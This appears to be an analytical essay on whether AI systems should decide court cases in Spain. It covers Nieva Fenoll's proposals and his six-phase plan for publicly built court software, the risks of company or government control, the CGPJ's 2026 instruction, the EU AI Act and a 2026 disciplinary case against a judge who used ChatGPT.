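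Nieva Fenoll describes how a machine might judge a case. It could accept undisputed facts and, where neither side offers evidence, apply the rules on who has to prove what. Where the evidence conflicts, it would give each item a reliability score and accept a fact above a set threshold. This would replace the judge's own conviction about the facts. On questions of law, it could rely on rules that a high court of human judges had worked out in earlier cases, which Bonet Navarro calls deferred human justice. The high court would hear new kinds of case and keep the rules up to date. People would also still sit on the Constitutional Court and on juries, and review criminal convictions.

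This largely resolves the worry that case law would freeze, because people would keep developing the law while the machine applied it. It does less to protect the right of defence, because the AI would generally be the only instance in civil cases, and to reach the high court a party would have to show that case law needed a new or different rule. A tenant who lost because the machine misread an ordinary receipt might have no human to appeal to.

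The scores are another weak point. Bonet Navarro would score witnesses partly on physical reactions picked up by sensors, but Nieva-Fenoll thinks nobody can truly determine whether a person is lying. A percentage would make such evidence look more exact than it is.

Bonet Navarro also proposes a transition in which judges review the machine's drafts. Once judges approved most of the drafts, the machine could decide alone. But a high approval rate may partly reflect automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. A better test would have judges decide the same cases without seeing the drafts.

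Nieva Fenoll's argument is stronger when he asks critics to compare the machine with real courts. Judges also make mistakes, so showing that software is imperfect proves little against it. He regards delay as almost the only real ill of the justice system. He also thinks suitable legislation and a modern reading of the Constitution could overcome the legal objections. He may be right, but making it lawful for machines to judge cases would not show that they should.

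### Exactness and justice

Better technology would not change Del Moral's mind. He grants, too generously, that machines do not make mistakes, but still denies that they can do justice. Justice means giving each person their due, but he thinks a machine builds uniform answers from other people's cases.

He illustrates this with a story about a young judge in a small town in northern Spain more than sixty years ago. The judge had to evict a pregnant woman with a small daughter, whose husband had left and stopped paying the rent. He postponed the eviction until after the birth, again when relatives failed to take the family in, and then once more. When the landlord appealed, the judge replied that he knew the law did not allow these delays, but that "above the law is the heart". Local lawyers began quoting the phrase whenever the law was against them, and the judge eventually asked for a transfer.

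Del Moral does not endorse the phrase. He thinks that applying the law requires the heart, but that the heart does not stand above the law. The story is awkward for Nieva Fenoll because it concerns an eviction for unpaid rent, a procedure he would often automate. The file would have looked like any other, because what made the case different came out only when the woman spoke to the judge. But the story also shows a drawback of relying on sympathy, since the landlord went without his property while the judge broke the rules.

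Del Moral holds that a court of human beings must always decide criminal cases. In civil cases, he allows two parties to submit their dispute to an AI if both agree, just as they could settle it by drawing lots, but he would not accept a general obligation to use one. He is therefore stricter than Nieva Fenoll about payment orders, which would go to a machine under Nieva Fenoll's approach whether or not the debtor agreed, but more permissive about a complex contract dispute between two willing companies, which that approach would reserve for a judge.

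### The premises of 2022 and the AI of 2026

Nieva Fenoll wrote in May 2022 that AI had reached a technological standstill. He also thought that a machine could only draw on past data, whereas people can improvise. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, and by 2026 AI systems were finding original solutions to long-standing mathematical problems. The standstill has ended, and machines can now be creative in at least some fields. Mathematics has an advantage over law, however, because a computer can check a proof step by step, while nothing comparable can confirm that a ruling suits a new situation. Nieva Fenoll wrote that he meant his warnings for when the technology sped up again.

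Researchers have also begun to give language models the same tasks as real judges. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Precedent strongly affected the model's rulings and sympathy did not, while the human judges showed the opposite pattern.

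This supports Nieva Fenoll's view that a machine is harder to move to pity, at least in this test. It also complicates his case for human empathy. The defendant's appeal had no bearing on the legal question, so a judge who responds to it shows the kind of favour that impartiality excludes. The experiment used a single case and a model that newer ones have surpassed. It did not test whether a model can recognize personal circumstances that are legally relevant.

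The arguments that have weakened are therefore those about ability. A capable model may be able to apply an old rule to a new situation, distinguish between two similar cases and propose an interpretation that no court has adopted. The premises of 2022 no longer settle whether it does these things well enough for a court, so that question now needs experiments.

The arguments about legitimacy do not depend on those premises. However accurate the model becomes, a defendant still needs a way to challenge its decision, and a profile is still the wrong basis for a conviction. The objection to rule by programmers grows stronger as machines become more creative. A program that could develop the law, rather than only apply settled rules, would be making choices that the Constitution assigns to parliament and the judges, and its skill would not give it the authority to make them.

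## Who should build and control court software

In his 2022 Spanish article, Nieva Fenoll warns that the government and its ministries will usually pay for the technology behind court algorithms. Full automation could then let the government impose its position over the will of the judges. He cites two articles on AI in Chinese courts to support the warning.

Whoever pays for a program can write its specification, choose the supplier and decide when to update it. Ministries are also parties to many lawsuits. Suppose a social security ministry keeps losing disability cases because courts accept reports from family doctors. If it also pays for the software that sorts those cases, it could have the program mark every file without a specialist's report as incomplete. The change would reach every court at once, without anyone at the ministry having to contact a judge.

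In 2022, Nieva Fenoll briefly proposed that jurists with firm democratic values work alongside the programmers, with strict democratic control over the choice of both. He set out a much fuller plan in an April 2023 article, republished in 2024, but by then he was mainly worried about private companies.

### What a company could do by changing only the speed

Companies such as Google and Microsoft finance much AI development. Nieva Fenoll argues that democratic institutions struggle to control firms this large. He sees an early form of private justice in the dispute services of eBay and Meta, where the company is both a party and the judge, or at least the mediator.

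He thinks that if states relied on such firms for court software, its speed would impress everyone and governments would eventually hand over control of the rulings too. A firm would have no stake in most cases and could handle them well. Its good reputation would hide what it did in the few cases that affected its business.

In his main example, a large company's algorithm handles eviction cases, and an executive there wants to take over a housing market. The executive slows the cases down. Small owners who live on the rent from a flat can no longer count on removing a tenant who stops paying, so they sell. With more flats for sale, prices fall and the company buys. Once it has no rivals, it sets prices and rents as it likes, and it can speed evictions up again to protect its own income.

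An invented example shows how much speed matters. A landlord charges €900 a month, and her tenant stops paying. She loses €3,600 if the eviction takes four months and €14,400 if it takes sixteen. The slower court still evicts the same tenants and every ruling may be correct, so an appeal court that read the rulings one by one would find nothing to overturn.

The later steps are less certain. Owners could ask for larger deposits instead of selling, other investors would bid for the cheap flats, and angry landlords would complain to politicians long before one company owned the market.

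Nieva Fenoll thinks the same method would work with unpaid debts, because a large firm can survive slow debt collection that bankrupts its smaller competitors. He adds two examples from criminal law, in which the most obvious beneficiary is a government. If courts dealt badly with petty theft, people might feel unsafe and accept laws that restrict their freedom. A program could also be more or less quick to find hate crimes in social media posts, depending on how much free speech someone wanted to allow.

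### Why outside auditors might fail

Nieva Fenoll doubts that auditors would help if a state hired a company to build court software, because the program would be a black box, meaning that the people it affects could not inspect how it turns inputs into outputs. Even insiders sometimes struggle to follow how an algorithm develops, and he considers this practically impossible for outsiders. An auditor also depends on the company to show the version that courts use, and the company can change it after the visit.

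Yet outsiders could probably detect the eviction scheme just from the dates on which cases began and ended. If the typical eviction went from four months to sixteen after an update, the change would be obvious without anyone reading the code. ProPublica's journalists found the unequal error rates of COMPAS in a similar way, by comparing its scores with later arrests.

Outsiders would have more trouble proving that a delay was deliberate, or noticing a small change that affected only one company's competitors. These difficulties are good reasons to publish court data and keep a copy of every version of the program, but they do not show that outside audits are useless. Nieva Fenoll himself wants periodic outside checks on the staff of his public alternative.

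### A public plan in six phases

Nieva Fenoll concludes that states urgently need their own organisation of engineers, computer scientists and mathematicians to design court software. In the first phase of his plan, the state would recruit these specialists, perhaps along with sociologists and psychologists. It would examine their personalities as well as their skills, to exclude fanatics and find flexible, pragmatic people who would not use the job to impose their politics. The recruits would have the same guarantees of independence and objectivity as judges, since they would be automating part of the judges' work.

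The second phase defines the software's purpose. Besides automating simple procedures and enforcement, the software could help judges with interim measures (orders a court makes before its final decision), evidence and drafting legal reasoning.

In the third phase, a law passed by a broad majority would specify which procedures a machine may decide. It would also regulate recruitment, the personality checks and the periodic outside review of the staff's work.

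The fourth phase, collecting data, can begin earlier. Judges and court clerks would fill in questionnaires about their decisions, ideally in every case but at first only in some. Judges would explain in far more detail than the reasons for judgment usually give why they preferred one interpretation of a law, believed a witness or found an expert convincing. Nieva Fenoll expects legal scholars to help write the questions.

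If judges often decide by intuition, a questionnaire may collect explanations they construct afterwards, and the software would learn from those. Nieva Fenoll partly acknowledges this problem and hopes that psychologists can help judges understand their own decisions better. The completed forms would also put judicial independence at risk, because a record of why each judge believes or disbelieves people could help anyone who wanted to influence promotions. Removing the judges' names would reduce that risk.

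In the fifth phase, the technicians build the tool without taking the shortcut of loading all past rulings into a system like ChatGPT. In the sixth, the state discloses the algorithms so that parties and their lawyers know what they are facing. Companies usually refuse to disclose them, citing intellectual property, but Nieva Fenoll thinks a public company would not object on that ground. He also rejects national security as an excuse, since the justice system "is not a secret society".

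Nieva Fenoll fears that the state would later become unwilling to pay for maintenance and hand the system to a private firm, as states have sometimes done with postal, energy and health services. He thinks this would amount to letting a company train and select the judges, and that no audit would make it acceptable. The comparison is convincing for a program that decides cases alone, but less so for a firm that only repairs the servers of a legal search engine.

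Language models also make it harder to keep companies out from the start. Training a leading model costs far more than writing a program for payment orders, so a public body would probably adapt an existing model. It could control updates by running the model on its own computers, but a company would still have chosen the training data.

### Whether public ownership keeps the government out

A public body would keep companies at a distance, but it could also bring back the danger raised in 2022 of a government paying for the software. Nieva Fenoll raises a similar objection himself, noting that the state creates Big Brother in George Orwell's novel *1984*. He replies that democracies have the means to prevent this.

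The plan contains two such means. The first, the law passed by a broad majority, would stop a government acting alone from adding evictions to the list of automated procedures. But a ministry might still be able to slow evictions down with just a smaller budget or a technical update that the law does not mention.

The second is to give programmers the guarantees of judges. A programmer whom the minister cannot dismiss is freer to refuse an improper order. But Nieva Fenoll complains in the same article that political parties place loyal people in the highest courts, and that many judges know their promotion depends on such connections. If the guarantees have not prevented this among judges, they may not prevent it among programmers. A party could also capture the software office more easily than the courts, because it would need to influence one director instead of thousands of judges.

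The personality checks could make matters worse. Nieva Fenoll says they are no different from what any competent human resources department does, though he admits they are unheard of in public-sector hiring. Somebody would have to decide who counts as a fanatic, and a government could use that power to reject its critics. The checks also favor flexible people who think only of completing the assignment, and such people may be the least likely to refuse an improper instruction.

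Checking programmers' work would be safer than checking their character. For example, the office could require two people to approve every change, and could run each new version on the same set of old cases before courts used it. A programmer's opinions would then matter less, because colleagues would see how those opinions affected the results.

### What disclosure achieves with a language model

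Disclosure works best for a program with fixed rules. If payment order software treats a letter as received after ten days, a lawyer can find that rule and argue that it is unlawful. Nieva Fenoll accepts that nobody can check an algorithm at a glance, and asks that a technical review always be possible.

Publishing the billions of numbers that make up a large language model would let an expert run and test it, even though none of them is a rule that a lawyer could quote. The expert could submit the same claim with a Spanish surname and then a Moroccan one to see whether the answer changed. To reproduce the model's output in a particular case, she would also need the exact version, the court's instructions to the model and the documents it used.

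Disclosure has a drawback here too, because a bank with a copy of the model could try hundreds of wordings and file the one that produced the best result. Most borrowers could not afford to do the same.

### What Spain allows in 2026

The April 2023 article is the latest text found in which Nieva Fenoll discusses who should control court software. It predates the main Spanish and European rules on the subject.

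In January 2026, the Consejo General del Poder Judicial (CGPJ), the governing council of Spain's judges, adopted *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial*. Under this instruction, judges may use only AI tools that the CGPJ or the authorities responsible for the courts have provided. They may use these to search for law, organise files and prepare summaries or internal notes. They may also use a draft ruling, provided that the system produces it only when they want it, they can change all of it, and they review it fully and critically.

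Judges may not delegate decisions, the assessment of evidence or the interpretation of the law to a machine. They may not use AI to profile people or assess their risk unless legislation expressly allows it. They may use other tools, such as commercial chatbots, only for study and preparation with publicly accessible material, and must never enter case data into them.

The CGPJ is stricter than Nieva Fenoll about replacing judges with AI, because it makes no exception for repetitive cases. But its instruction applies only to judges, and it cites a 2023 Spanish decree-law that provides for automated court actions. The instruction therefore does not determine what software may do in the parts of a payment order procedure that court clerks handle.

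The CGPJ is more permissive than Nieva Fenoll about assistance. It allows a tool to write a complete draft, which is the easiest thing for a judge to copy, whereas he would mostly have the tool offer criteria. The CGPJ's instruction relies on the judge's own review to prevent automation bias. It also forbids using results that directly or indirectly condition a judge's freedom of judgement. Read literally, this would exclude a search engine whose ranking influences which precedents the judge reads, yet the instruction expressly permits searches.

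The instruction regulates who supplies the tools but not who builds them, so a ministry could buy one from a private company and pass it on to judges. The ministry could also have a state-owned company build one, such as the engineering firm Ineco. This would remove the private owner whom Nieva Fenoll fears, but the government would still control the company.

The CGPJ, the judges' council, must audit the tools that ministries and regional governments pay for and supply, which partly addresses the 2022 warning. However, the instruction requires no outside audit of the CGPJ's own tools, and the council's documentation centre already supports some projects that generate draft judgments. The CGPJ also has political ties, since parliament elects its members, and a dispute between the parties delayed their replacement from 2018 to 2024. The instruction also does not require anyone to publish the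 algorithms or the audit results, so it leaves out the last phase of Nieva Fenoll's plan.

### The European rules and their supervisor

The EU's 2024 AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Public and private suppliers must document these systems, keep records of their operation and make human oversight possible. Suppliers of court systems normally carry out the required assessment themselves, which would not reassure anyone who distrusts them. The Act's preamble states that AI may support judges but should not replace them in making the final decision.

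These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to court tools, because the later one is for AI built into regulated products.

Each member state must also appoint authorities to check that systems on the market comply. In October 2024 the CGPJ asked to do this for the courts, to protect judicial independence. Otherwise, a government agency might supervise software that judges use in lawsuits against the government. The Spanish government agreed in a draft law of March 2025, which gave the task to the CGPJ's data protection directorate. In El Derecho's *Uso indebido de la IA en resoluciones judiciales y actos procesales*, one contributor writes that the bill on AI governance was still before parliament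 in autumn 2026.

### The judge who forgot to delete his questions

A 2026 disciplinary case showed how hard it is to tell afterwards whether AI assisted a judge or replaced him. According to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026), a judge on a provincial court uploaded the whole case file to ChatGPT, drafted a ruling from its answers and forgot to delete his questions from the text. The Portugal Post's *European Courts Draw Hard Line* (2026) adds that the judge presented the draft to the others on the panel as his own legal analysis.

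The official who brought the disciplinary charge proposed a 15-day suspension and a fine of €501. Zol FM's *CGPJ multa a juez por usar ChatGPT en una sentencia* explains that he objected to the judge using AI as a partial substitute for judging. The public prosecutor's office wanted no penalty. The CGPJ's disciplinary commission voted by a majority to fine the judge €1,000 for revealing case information outside official channels. It rejected the more serious charge because it considered that ChatGPT had helped the judge without replacing him.

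The fine therefore protects confidentiality more than independence. If the judge had used an authorised tool in the same way, he would not have sent the file to an outside company. The CGPJ would then have had to show that he had not properly reviewed the draft, and it might never have suspected anything without the forgotten questions.

Records of use could help, and the CGPJ requires authorised systems to make their operations traceable. But the CGPJ also disciplines judges, and if it could read everything they typed while thinking about a case, some might avoid asking unpopular questions. Access would have to be limited to specific complaints, preferably with the approval of someone outside the disciplinary process.

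The fine also doesn't settle what happens to the parties. El Derecho points out that Spanish procedural law has no express rule on whether a ruling remains valid after a judge has misused AI to write it. Someone who loses such a case may see the judge punished and still not know whether the judgment can be set aside.
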